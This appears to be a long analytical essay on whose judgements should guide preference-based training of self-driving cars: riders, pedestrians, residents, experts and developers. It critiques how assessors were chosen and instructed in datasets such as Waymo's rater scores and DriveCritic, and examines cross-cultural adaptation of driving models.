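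Riders' partiality toward themselves could enter training data through takeovers, even if no one surveys them. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, asked 500 Korean students to imagine a car heading either off a cliff or into a group of pedestrians. If the car was about to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% said they would take over, compared with 59.4% if it was about to sacrifice the pedestrians. A method that treats takeovers as complaints, like the one in *Improving While Deployed*, might therefore record more complaints about danger to the rider than about danger to others.

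Among students who wanted the path the car had already chosen, 77.4% would still take over when their own life was at stake, and 34.3% would when the pedestrians' lives were at stake.

All of this concerns life and death, whereas most driving style is a matter of seconds and metres. The rider and the pedestrian have the same kind of conflict in both cases, but people's answers about cliffs shouldn't be used to estimate how selfish they are about lane changes.

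### People outside the car

A familiar principle in democratic theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Pedestrians and cyclists have a strong claim under this principle because the car exposes them to risk, they get nothing from the ride, and they have no bodywork to protect them. The US Department of Transportation took a similar view in 2016. It wanted the algorithms that resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality to draw on input from regulators, "drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users", according to the policy quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Will U.S. DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safer* (2016).

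The principle doesn't settle how much say each person should get. A car that squeezes past a cyclist affects her far more than it affects someone who hears it from a window, and giving them equal votes would ignore that.

Other drivers have a claim because they must predict what the car will do. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers reported how safe they felt as an automated car merged in front of or behind them. One complained that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", where a passenger might have noticed only a slight hesitation.

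The strongest objection to letting outsiders decide is that the car's caution doesn't inconvenience them. Another driver would like the car to give way every time. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that pedestrians will learn to cross in front of automated cars wherever they like, that cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and that delivery drivers will double-park without fear of a confrontation. This is a forecast in an opinion piece, but the incentive is real. It is a reason not to let people outside the car decide alone, and the same problem arises if riders decide alone.

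Pedestrians don't all want the same thing either. A study from Coventry University sorted its participants into risk-averse, resolute and indecisive groups. A developer who recruits pedestrians from a walking club may get mostly one of these groups.

In practice, assessors also usually watch clips from the driver's position, so they don't see what it is like to stand at the kerb while a car approaches. Asking a driver to imagine it is a poor substitute. If the trajectory comes from a simulator, the developer can render it again from the kerb, a bicycle or the next car, and show it to people who often travel that way. *eHMI for All* (2026), a study of external displays on automated cars, used virtual reality to put people in the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver, and asked them how safe they felt.

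Ordinary video can reach more people. In *Autonomy bias*, 1,133 participants in British Columbia each rated eight clips of vehicles meeting pedestrians. Recorded drives are harder to use this way because the car's cameras did not film the scene from the kerb. The developer would have to reconstruct that view or ask the people who were there.

### The same manoeuvre from inside and outside

Few experiments study passengers and pedestrians together, as Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024) note in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022) offers the most direct comparison, with 40 drivers rating the safety of eight ways for an automated car to yield. The car braked in one of four patterns and stopped either two or five metres from the pedestrian. Participants experienced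 each manoeuvre both from the pavement in virtual reality and from the driver's seat of a moving simulator.

The 20 younger participants, aged 25 on average, gave similar ratings on the pavement and in the car. The 20 older participants, aged about 67 on average, felt safer on the pavement. Their gap was largest for an emergency stop that ended five metres short, which they rated 67 out of 100 as pedestrians and 36 points lower as passengers.

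Bellet and colleagues think the older pedestrians had trouble seeing how abruptly the car was braking. If so, role affected people's perception rather than their preferences. Signals on the car and a crossing projected onto the road brought the older pedestrians' ratings closer to those of the younger ones. Training on the original ratings could teach a car that slamming on the brakes is an acceptable way to yield. But the researchers had decided beforehand that the emergency stop was inappropriate, and a developer who discards every rating that looks mistaken is no longer really consulting pedestrians.

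People's roles can also lead them to preferences that go against their self-interest. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. They randomly assigned each person to imagine being a passenger or a pedestrian. When the cart got stuck behind someone on foot, passengers mostly wanted it to stay behind. Pedestrians mostly said they would step aside, often because having a cart behind them made them anxious.

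Both groups were being polite, but the passengers' courtesy bothered the pedestrians. A developer who asked only passengers would build a cart that drives patiently and might never learn that this made pedestrians feel followed. However, the participants saw only sketches, and the two groups answered slightly different questions. Pedestrians chose their own reaction, while passengers said what they expected the cart or the people around it to do.

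Izquierdo and colleagues used a real automated car at a crossing, with a backup driver on board. Pedestrians felt safer when the car braked gently and also signalled with a light strip on its bumper. A screen inside made passengers more confident only when the car braked aggressively, so the two groups needed different information about the same stop.

These three studies are all small, and none trained a driving policy on its ratings. They still give a developer good reason to doubt that it can infer pedestrians' judgements from riders'.

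### Residents, experts and developers

Residents live with the cars every day, even if they never share a lane with them, and put up with blocked kerbs and queues outside their homes. In Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026), a contributor who lives in Los Angeles says of the city's automated cars: "I ride in them. I also watch them stop in active travel lanes". He is both a rider and a resident, and a survey of riders would record only his views as a rider.

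The best objection to asking residents is that a street also serves people passing through, whom local voters have little reason to consider. Residents' formal power is also uncertain, at least in the United States. Traditionally, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use, but Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over who writes the rules for automated cars. According to Vital City, New York's governor proposed robotaxi pilots in January 2026 that would have needed local communities' approval, then withdrew the plan in February. Even that plan would have given communities a say only over whether the cars could come, not over how they drive, such as how closely they follow a bicycle.

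Experts have a different kind of claim because they can better predict what a manoeuvre will cause. A driving instructor or safety engineer can see that a smooth lane change left no room for error, which an ordinary viewer would miss. But this knowledge doesn't settle whose delay or discomfort matters more. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* advised against unnecessary yielding where it could confuse or unsettle passengers. The advice may be sound, but calling yielding unnecessary already involves weighing the passenger's interests against those of the person waiting to cross.

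The developer has a claim because it has to turn everyone's judgements into one car that works, and it often has to answer for the result. It also knows things about the policy's weaknesses that no assessor could. The argument against asking the developer is its commercial interest. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023) says that these companies "need to serve their bottom line". Riders who dislike the driving can take their money elsewhere, but pedestrians can't, so a developer left to itself will tend to give riders' preferences the most weight.

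### What a poll of the public can settle

One way to avoid choosing among these groups is to ask everybody. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a car should spare in hypothetical crashes. Takaguchi and colleagues report that it gathered almost 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

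The case for polling the public is that most people are riders, walkers and residents at different times, so they have some reason to consider every side. But Moral Machine respondents found the website and chose to take part, so even a very large sample of them may not be representative. The format also shaped the answers. When a follow-up by Bigman and Gray, which Takaguchi and colleagues cite, added the option to treat the groups equally, about 40% of respondents chose it.

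A better sample wouldn't answer the deeper objection that a popular attitude may be wrong. Even if most people would rather save a child than a pensioner, it doesn't follow that a car should act on that preference. In rule 9 of its report, the ethics commission that advised the German government in 2017 rejected any distinction by age or other personal features in unavoidable crashes, however popular such distinctions might be. In the same rule, it held that driverless cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save their occupants.

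Defenders of polling can reply that correctness and legitimacy are different aims. A decision is correct if the best reasons support it, and legitimate if people, including those who would have decided otherwise, have good reason to accept how it was made. Engineers working alone might reach the correct answer and still have no standing to impose it on a city. This reply is persuasive for much of driving style. Once a gap for a lane change is safe, there may be no single correct size for it, so the remaining task is to choose fairly among acceptable answers.

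But legitimacy also depends on who is asked and how. Visitors to the Moral Machine were answering puzzles and had no reason to think they were making policy, and people who never saw the website had no chance to object. A smaller poll with a random sample, a clear purpose and some time for discussion would have a better claim to settle anything.

The two best-known European bodies gave the public a role in discussing the rules, but neither proposed to settle the matter by opinion poll. Both also set limits that a majority of riders could not override. The German commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and reviewed by an independent expert body. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that automated cars adapt to pedestrians and cyclists rather than the reverse. It also called for public deliberation about the ethical principles behind hard cases.

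### Where preference ends

The usual compromise is to let people's preferences decide only among trajectories that are already legal and safe. If $C$ is the set of those trajectories and $r$ is the reward learned from assessors, the policy should choose

$$\max_{\tau \in C} \; r(\tau)$$

Assessors then influence how large a gap the car leaves above the safe minimum, how smoothly it brakes and how assertively it merges, but not whether it runs a red light. Wang and colleagues lost this separation in their lane-changing study when they dropped the collision penalty.

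The formula doesn't specify who draws the boundary of $C$, and people disagree about where it lies. For example, a robotaxi arrives at a restaurant on a rainy evening. The only space near the door is a bicycle lane, and the nearest legal space is 150 metres away. The passenger considers stopping in the lane a matter of convenience, since human taxi drivers do it all the time, but a cyclist who has to swerve into traffic to get round the car considers it a matter of safety.

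The law can favor the cyclist without determining what the car will do. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* reports, citing The Washington Post, that Waymo's cars collected 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with $65,065 in fines. A company could treat such fines as a cost of good service, and obeying the law would then be a preference to weigh against the fine. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) welcomes a study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but points out that such statistics don't capture blocked bicycle lanes. It calls for a plain-language "safety contract" that tells road users how the cars will behave around blocked lanes and cyclists.

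A strict ban also has drawbacks. The car might stop in the traffic lane instead and hold up a bus, or leave a passenger who walks with a stick 150 metres from the door. Someone has to decide whether the ban allows exceptions before any assessor compares two clips of the drop-off, and the passenger and the cyclist both have a claim to be heard in that decision.

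## Who the assessors have been, and what they were told

Developers and researchers have used trained raters, students, paid online volunteers and a member of the research team as assessors. They have rarely sought out people who ride in automated cars, cycle past them or live on their routes. Their papers often omit how many people took part or where those people drive, as Wang and colleagues' lane-changing study did.

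The fullest account comes from Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which released rare and difficult driving scenes along with trained raters' scores for possible trajectories. Researchers at NVIDIA helped build *DriveCritic* from pairs of trajectories. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reused those pairs and added a larger set of yes-or-no verdicts. *The Ethical Decision Head* collected preferences about unavoidable crashes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assessors' beliefs about a car change which driving they prefer.

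| Judgements | Who judged | What they saw | What they had to decide | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo ratings (Xu and colleagues) | Trained raters, whom the paper also calls experts | Camera images, a map and other road users' recorded movements, with candidate trajectories drawn in | Which three trajectories to rate, and a score from 0 to 10 for each | Number of raters, location, driving experience, raters per scene, agreement |
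| 1,166 test pairs (*DriveCritic*) | The paper's main author | Pairs of four-second trajectories in recorded scenes | Which of the two is better | Agreement with anyone else, which nobody measured |
| 4,564 training pairs (*DriveCritic*) | Nobody: a default label for 2,626 pairs, the language model GPT-5 for 1,938 | As above | As above | How often a person would agree with these labels |
| 10,732 driving segments (Sun and colleagues) | Human annotators | Recordings of human driving | Whether the driving is reasonable in its context, and why | Number, training, location, agreement |
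| Crash preferences (*The Ethical Decision Head*) | Two people from a college population | Pairs of simulated trajectories | Which is more ethically appropriate | Number of pairs, agreement, most personal details |
| Belief experiment (Dandekar and colleagues) | 138 online participants in the final analysis | Pairs of simulator videos, side by side | Which they prefer, how confident they are, and why | Countries |

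### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

Waymo's data set has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues looked for situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a flock of birds on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, their software kept about 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. Waymo has released the raters' scores for 479 validation segments but keeps the scores for the 1,505 test segments hidden so that it can use them to rank other people's systems.

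A labeller first watches the whole clip, identifies "the correct driving decision" and marks the earliest moment when the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond. A prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually sends fewer than 12 to the raters. The raters pick three. At least one must be good driving, and the others should show different and possibly worse behaviour.

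Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, which includes hesitation and needless lane changes. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more if a trajectory has several faults.

Under this rubric, a trajectory that breaks a traffic law but is otherwise perfect scores 8, the same as a legal, safe trajectory that brakes once unnecessarily and then hesitates. The legal one could score even lower, because the rater may deduct extra for the combination. If each kind of fault counts once, a trajectory with all five keeps 2 points, so a rater can give 0 or 1 only by using discretion. A trajectory that causes a crash, reacts late and breaks the law keeps 4 points before any discretionary deduction. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a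 safe and feasible trajectory, which allows two major faults.

Raters probably use their discretion to avoid the oddest of these results. But the rubric still sets how heavily lawbreaking counts relative to over-caution, and whoever wrote it chose that weighting before any rater looked at a scene.

The five criteria come close to describing the careful and competent driver. None of them covers whether the driving is natural, familiar or considerate, and they address comfort only through braking. Our viewer who found the lane change at 25 metres rude could not take off a point for rudeness, and would have to call it unsafe instead. Xu and colleagues still call the scores human driving preference labels.

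They also don't report how many raters scored each scene. A published 8 could be one person's score or the average of ten, and nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a second rater would have given a 6. *DriveCritic*, citing Waymo's challenge page, says that without a public rubric it is unclear how a 7 differs from an 8. Xu and colleagues' paper does provide the rubric, so outsiders can now criticise its weights, but not how consistently raters apply them.

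### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo turns these ratings into a measure for new driving policies, the Rater Feedback Score. It compares the policy's planned trajectory with each of the three rated ones, 3 and 5 seconds after the decision. If $s$ is the raters' score for one of the three, the plan earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

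where $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's distances from the rated trajectory along and across the direction of travel, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances. For a car starting at 40 km/h or more, the tolerances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values below walking pace. A plan within both tolerances earns the full $s$. The score takes the best result among the three trajectories at each instant, averages the two instants and raises anything below 4 to 4.

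Suppose raters gave a trajectory 9 points, and a policy's plan is 6 metres further along the road than that trajectory at 3 seconds, where the tolerance is 4 metres. Then $m$ is 1.5, and the plan scores $9 \times 0.1^{0.5} = 2.85$. At 5 seconds the plan is 9 metres ahead, so $m$ is 1.25 and it scores 5.06. The average is 3.95, so the plan gets the minimum of 4 unless another rated trajectory fits better.

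Because of the minimum, the score can't distinguish good plans from bad ones when the raters didn't consider anything like them. A plan unlike any of the three rated trajectories gets 4, whether it would hit somebody or solve the problem in a considerate way that the candidates didn't include. A plan that closely follows a trajectory rated 1 also gets 4.

The score's tolerances let a car average almost 5 km/h faster than the rated trajectory over the first 3 seconds without penalty. Because only two positions count, a plan that brakes sharply and then speeds up can score the same as a smooth one that reaches the same positions. This may be acceptable for emergencies, where choosing the right manoeuvre matters most, but it makes the score a poor guide to driving style.

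Xu and colleagues tested the score by adding features that ought to improve a driving model. Training on the new scenes, using several cameras and sampling several plans raised the score in steps from 7.14 to 7.39. Across 19 submitted systems, the score correlated only mildly with how closely plans matched the recorded drive. These tests show that the score changes as engineers expect and measures more than imitation. They don't show whether people prefer the higher-scoring plans, because new assessors would have to compare the plans to establish that.

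### When the score becomes the reward

The policy Poutine used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward during reinforcement learning. It scored 7.986 on Waymo's hidden test, the best result among the systems Xu and colleagues describe in detail. AutoVLA, a similar model rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's larger gain to its reward, though the two systems also differed in their training data and in how they learned to explain a scene.

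Waymo has released ratings for only 479 segments, so Poutine's reward is presumably based on at most 1,437 rated trajectories, three per segment. The policy learns how the rubric trades off one driving goal against another, along with the raters' knowledge of hazards. A high test score doesn't show that those trade-offs are right, because the test uses the same rubric.

Poutine no longer leads. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) lists published methods, with scores of 8.079 for DriveMA-4B and 8.135 for the paper's own system, which adjusts how strongly a model's written reasoning steers its plan. Seo and Joa trained that adjustment on 120 of the rated validation scenes. Waymo's leaderboard may include unpublished entries with higher scores.

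The top two systems are 0.056 points apart, while one needless brake lowers a trajectory's score for that scene by a whole point. Averaging over many scenes cancels the raters' random errors, so a gap this small could be real. But averaging doesn't remove a habit the raters share, such as penalizing hesitation heavily, so the leading system may drive better or may suit these raters slightly better.

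### One researcher's verdicts

In *DriveCritic*, the main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, labelled all 1,166 test pairs. The author refined a written guideline while labelling and discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous. The labels were then checked against the guideline. The paper acknowledges that relying on one annotator may bias the labels. Its trained model agrees with these labels on 76% of pairs, which the paper describes as alignment with human experts, although the figure measures agreement with only one.

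No person labelled the training pairs individually. In the pairs that traded lane-keeping against progress, the researchers assumed the human driver's trajectory was better. For pairs that differed only in progress, they gave GPT-5 instructions based on the annotator's guideline, and its labels matched the annotator's on 82% of the test pairs. If the error rates from the test pairs hold for the training pairs, about one training label in eight differs from the one the annotator would have chosen.

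Sun and colleagues instead write that GPT-4 annotated the test pairs and humans verified them. *DriveCritic*'s own account is more credible, because it describes the procedure in detail and repeats in its list of limitations that it relied on a single annotator. Sun and colleagues seem to have conflated the machine-made training labels with the hand-made test labels. They may have written "GPT-4" because they cite the GPT-4 technical report even for GPT-5. The error is surprising, since two people worked on both papers, and it shows how easily the identity of an assessor gets lost when others reuse the labels.

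Sun and colleagues also removed pairs they considered ambiguous, cutting the test set from 1,166 to 862 and the training set from 4,564 to 3,597. They explain that in a typical removed pair, both trajectories were safe and valid and differed only slightly, for example with one creeping forward and the other standing still. But *DriveCritic*'s annotator had already discarded ambiguous pairs, and the paper says that every remaining pair shows a clear preference. The two teams therefore disagree about whether a quarter of the test pairs have a right answer.

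The published figures also imply that all 304 removed pairs had favoured the human driver, if the labels themselves stayed the same. Every pair sets a human driver's trajectory against an alternative. The annotator had preferred the human one in 912 pairs, of which 608 involved the lane-keeping trade-off and 304 differed only in progress. Sun and colleagues tested a baseline that picks whichever trajectory is closer to the human driver's. It always picks the human one, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs in which the label favours the human. On the filtered set its accuracy is 70.53%, which is 608 out of 862, so 304 of the original 912 pairs favouring the human are missing.

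That is exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the annotator preferred the human, who was always the slower of the two. Unless the match is a coincidence, the filtered test has no progress-only pairs left in which the slower driving wins. Accordingly, a rule-based score that favours progress agrees with the labels 56.5% of the time, up from 41.4% before filtering.

A search for ambiguous pairs would presumably find at least a few in which the annotator had narrowly preferred the faster car, though perhaps all of those preferences for the slower car really were too weak to count. Whatever the reason, the original benchmark reflected one researcher's apparent taste for patience and the filtered one does not, although both are presented as representing human preference.

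For their own data, Sun and colleagues chose recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on fixed rules, and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in its context. The annotators accepted a car that crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, and rejected one that crept too close to pedestrians on a right turn. The researchers cut the segments into 33,577 two-second windows, 15.3% of which counted as failures. Answers to a yes-or-no question like this can establish which driving is acceptable, but not which of two acceptable lane changes people would prefer.

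Annotators' judgments of what is reasonable also depend on the traffic rules they have in mind. The prompts for Sun and colleagues' model state that all visible signs and markings follow US rules, but the paper doesn't say whether the annotators received the same instruction or where they learned to drive.

### Realism and ethics

The earlier *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) used human feedback for a different purpose, to make the other vehicles in a simulator behave more realistically. It introduced what it describes as the first data set for this. Realism depends on how people typically drive, so someone judging it may rightly approve of a careless lane change.

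*The Ethical Decision Head* used the scenarios furthest from ordinary driving. In each of its 200 scenarios, braking can't prevent a collision, and the policy must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The paper describes its two preference raters as real people. The researchers chose them because they had never formally studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. Two other people applied a written codebook to the scenarios to test the rules rather than to express a preference.

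The researchers compared the trained policy with the codebook's utilitarian answer, the action that harms the fewest pedestrians. The policy trained with the raters' feedback chose that action in 42.5% of test scenarios, while training on a hand-written reward instead reached a peak of 90.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to the raters rewarding self-sacrifice and disliking actively redirecting harm, and they conclude in the abstract that RLHF learns ethics "as humans live it".

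Two raters are too few to support a conclusion about humans, as the paper acknowledges in its limitations section. The policy's behaviour also fits the moral explanation poorly. It kept swerving right but never swerved left, even though left was the utilitarian answer in half the scenarios. Someone who dislikes redirecting harm should object to swerving in either direction. A reward model overfitted to a few noisy comparisons could easily produce such a lopsided result, and the paper mentions overfitting in a caption. With more raters, the researchers could have checked whether the pattern came from people's morals or from the training.

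Small groups are common in this field. Li and colleagues, for example, used five evaluators for the driving styles in their tuning study.

### What a screen leaves out

Most of these assessors judged driving from lines on a map or from video, so they couldn't feel the car move. *DriveCritic* left comfort out of its analysis partly because people judge it less reliably by eye. If one car brakes at 2 metres per second squared and another at 4, their positions differ by only a metre after one second. That is easy to miss on a plot, but a passenger in the second car feels twice the force. Waymo's raters still have to decide from a screen whether braking is sudden or unnecessary.

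The assessors also know what happened next. Waymo's tool lets them move through the clip and compare each candidate trajectory with the recorded movements of other road users. This helps them spot collisions, but it gives them information that no driver had. Suppose a parked van hides a playground gate and one trajectory slows down for it. Slowing is an equally good decision whether or not a child then runs out, but it looks exemplary if the recording shows a child running out, and if nobody appears it looks overcautious and may lose 2 points.

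Another weakness of the recording is that the other road users were reacting to what the real car did. If a candidate trajectory cuts in front of a cyclist, the cyclist on the screen keeps riding as she did in the recording. The rater has to imagine her braking or swerving, and will probably underestimate how much the manoeuvre disturbs her.

### Beliefs about the car

An assessor's view of a clip also depends on what they think the car can do. For example, a car stuck behind a slow vehicle on a road with one lane each way could legally overtake and save time. Whether a policy should learn to overtake there depends on how well the car will do it after training, and a clip of one successful overtake doesn't show that.

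Dandekar and colleagues build this into the Bradley-Terry model by replacing the reward of a clip with the advantage that the assessor sees in its actions:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha\,[A_{\text{belief}}(a)-A_{\text{belief}}(b)]\big)}$$

Here $A_{\text{belief}}$ adds up how much each action in the clip improves or worsens the car's prospects, assuming the car then drives as the assessor expects. The number $\alpha$ sets how reliably the assessor picks the better clip. An assessor who believes the car is clumsy sees less advantage in overtaking, even if they value time and safety as everyone else does. A standard reward model would wrongly represent that belief as a preference for slow driving.

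To test whether beliefs matter in practice, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove the same route for the same length of time. All the driving was legal, but in each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error in one clip and drove more cautiously in the other.

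The people who had watched the bad driving preferred caution more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the stronger preference for caution. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

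The result is plausible but not firmly established. After participants had watched the videos, the researchers' filtering and quality checks removed 113 of the 259 people, and the researchers dropped another 8 at random to leave 46 in each group. They then used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Watching a video of a crash might change who feels extremely confident, in which case the groups in the final analysis may differ in more than the video they saw.

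Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling assessors about the car's limits, or showing them its latest driving between rounds of questions. They tested the idea using artificial labels for an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent took random steps half the time, labels that accounted for those steps led to a better average result than labels that assumed perfect control (-7.36 against -8.45). But when it took random steps only 10% of the time, assuming perfect control worked better (3.11 against 1.47), so accurate beliefs about an agent's abilities don't always produce the most useful labels.

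Following this advice also has a drawback. If assessors make allowances for a clumsy car, their labels will go out of date as the car improves, and a later policy trained on them may be more cautious than necessary. The developer should at least record what assessors knew about the car. Xu and colleagues don't report what Waymo's raters knew or assumed about the car that would carry out the plans.

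### Small expert pools and house standards

There is a strong case for using a small pool of trained assessors when the hazards are rare. Most drivers have never had to avoid a falling scooter or share a junction with a cable car, and their first instinct may be dangerous. A trained assessor has seen many such scenes and knows the rules about emergency vehicles. A small pool is also more likely to apply the same criteria throughout. This matters when there are only a few thousand labels, because a reward model learns little from them if each assessor means something different by a score of 7.

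Consistency is less of an advantage than it appears, though, because one person can consistently apply a private standard. *DriveCritic* used one annotator to keep the criteria steady, and colleagues in the same field then rejected a quarter of the test verdicts as ambiguous. *DriveCritic* at least reports whose standard it used, so readers can discount it accordingly.

The more serious criticism is that these data sets present Waymo's own standard as human preference. Waymo selected the scenes, wrote the rubric, trained the raters and runs the ranking. A rater who follows the rubric reports how Waymo's criteria apply to a trajectory, and their own preferences enter mainly through discretionary deductions. Adding more raters trained on the same rubric would reduce random error but reproduce the same weights.

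I think the defence succeeds for collisions, broken laws and late reactions, where trained raters are likely to be right more often than the public. It fails for unnecessary braking and inefficiency, because those judgments depend on how much delay a little extra caution is worth, and training can get raters to agree on that without making their answer correct.

Researchers could use Waymo's released data to test cheaply how much this matters. They could show the three rated trajectories from each of the 479 scenes to ordinary drivers, cyclists and passengers in several cities, without the rubric and with the recording stopped at the moment of decision. If these people ranked the safe and legal trajectories in the same order as Waymo's raters did, the objection that the ratings reflect Waymo's own standard would be much weaker.

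## How driving cultures differ, and whether a policy should follow them

People in different cities might well rank the same trajectories differently because they are used to different traffic. On a crowded ring road, a two-second gap to the car in front can seem considerate to someone from one city, but naive to someone from a city where two cars would squeeze into it. A developer who takes a driving policy abroad therefore has to decide whether it should drive as local people do, as local people would like it to, or as it did at home.

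### What belongs to driving culture

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define driving culture as an "informal, conventional, collective behavioral pattern" among local drivers that goes beyond obeying the rules. Driving culture can differ between two cities in the same country and sometimes conflicts with the written rules.

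Traffic also differs between places for reasons that have little to do with culture. Britain limits motorway speed to 70 mph (113 km/h), while Germany has no general limit and only recommends 130 km/h, so a German doing 150 isn't necessarily bolder than a Briton doing 110. Road design matters too. British motorway slip roads mostly have two lanes and run fairly straight, while German ones generally have one lane and often curve. Drivers also have individual styles, and one driver's bad habit, such as tailgating, becomes part of the local culture only when most drivers nearby share it and expect it of each other.

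The distinction can be made exact. Let $o$ be a scene, including its speed limit, road layout and surrounding traffic, and let $p_A(\tau \mid o)$ be the distribution of trajectories that drivers in place A take in that scene. Places A and B have different driving cultures if $p_A(\tau \mid o)$ and $p_B(\tau \mid o)$ differ for the same scene. But a roadside camera in place A records

$$p_A(\tau)=\sum_o q_A(o)\,p_A(\tau \mid o)$$

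where $q_A(o)$ is how often each scene occurs there. Two places with identical habits will produce different recordings if one of them has more traffic jams.

Even a perfect measurement of how people drive wouldn't show how they want an automated car to drive. The students in Basu and colleagues' study tended to prefer a gentler style than their own, and in a city where drivers often cut in, many people may still resent a robotaxi that does it.

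### Motorways in Germany, China and the United States

Lu and colleagues compared recordings of motorway traffic in three countries. Cars in Germany mostly travelled at 54 to 162 km/h, while cars in China and the United States mostly travelled at 0 to 90 km/h. The researchers wanted to adapt a driving model from a country with many recordings to one with few, so they looked for a way to separate the behaviour drivers share across countries from local habits.

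Their model receives the car's speed, its acceleration and a measure of time to collision with neighbouring cars in eight directions, over four successive moments. It returns the car's next acceleration, both along the road and sideways. Inside the model, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\Psi(s,a)^\top w$$

Here $\Psi$, the "driving archetype", is a neural network that summarises an action's consequences in 12 numbers, with later consequences counting less. The "driving culture" $w$ is a list of 12 weights that determine how much each number counts.

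To move the model from Germany to China, Lu and colleagues first set all 12 weights to one and trained $\Psi$ on the German recordings. They then froze $\Psi$ and adjusted only the weights until the model's accelerations matched those of Chinese drivers. Fitting 12 weights takes far less data than training a whole network. They used 1.33% of the Chinese recordings, and 2.2% of the American recordings to move the model to the United States. If those shares refer to distance driven, they come to about 87 km and 111 km.

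The recalibrated model changed lanes about as often as local drivers did, in 32% of drives in China and 29% in the United States. A standard network trained from scratch on 5% of the local recordings changed lanes in 53% and 56% of drives, and it came close to the local drivers' rates only when trained on all the recordings. The two models also differ in design, so the recalibrated model's earlier training on German data may not explain the whole difference.

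The model does not cleanly separate archetype from culture. Because the weights stay at one while $\Psi$ learns from German drivers, $\Psi$ absorbs specifically German habits even though it is supposed to be universal. The weights also have no fixed meaning. If one of the 12 numbers in $\Psi$ doubled and its weight halved, the model would drive exactly as before. So $w$ is best understood as a correction to German driving, which can be useful even if it doesn't describe Chinese or American culture.

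### Why the speeds need not be cultural

The three sets of recordings differ in much more than the country where they were made. The Chinese recordings come from a data set whose makers presented it as a resource for traffic-jam assistance. The American ones, known as NGSIM, show busy California freeways in 2005, while drones filmed the German ones on motorways more than a decade later. In the notation above, $q(o)$ differs so much between the countries that we can infer very little about $p(\tau \mid o)$ from the raw speeds. Lu and colleagues exclude traffic regulations, signs and road infrastructure from their study.

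The study ranked drivers by a combination of speed and acceleration and labelled the thirds conservative, moderate and aggressive. The conservative Chinese drivers averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. Hardly anyone chooses to drive that slowly on a motorway, so these drivers were probably stuck behind other cars. The aggressive Chinese drivers averaged 54 km/h, which is where the German range begins.

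Lu and colleagues also ran the German model in Chinese traffic without recalibrating it, and its average speeds were close to those of the local drivers.

| Group of drivers in China | Recorded speed (m/s) | German model, no local data (m/s) | German model, recalibrated (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Conservative" | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| "Moderate" | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| "Aggressive" | 15.1 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

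A model of German driving drives at Chinese speeds in Chinese traffic. If culture explained most of the speed gap between the two countries, the unadapted model should have driven noticeably faster than local drivers, at least where it had room.

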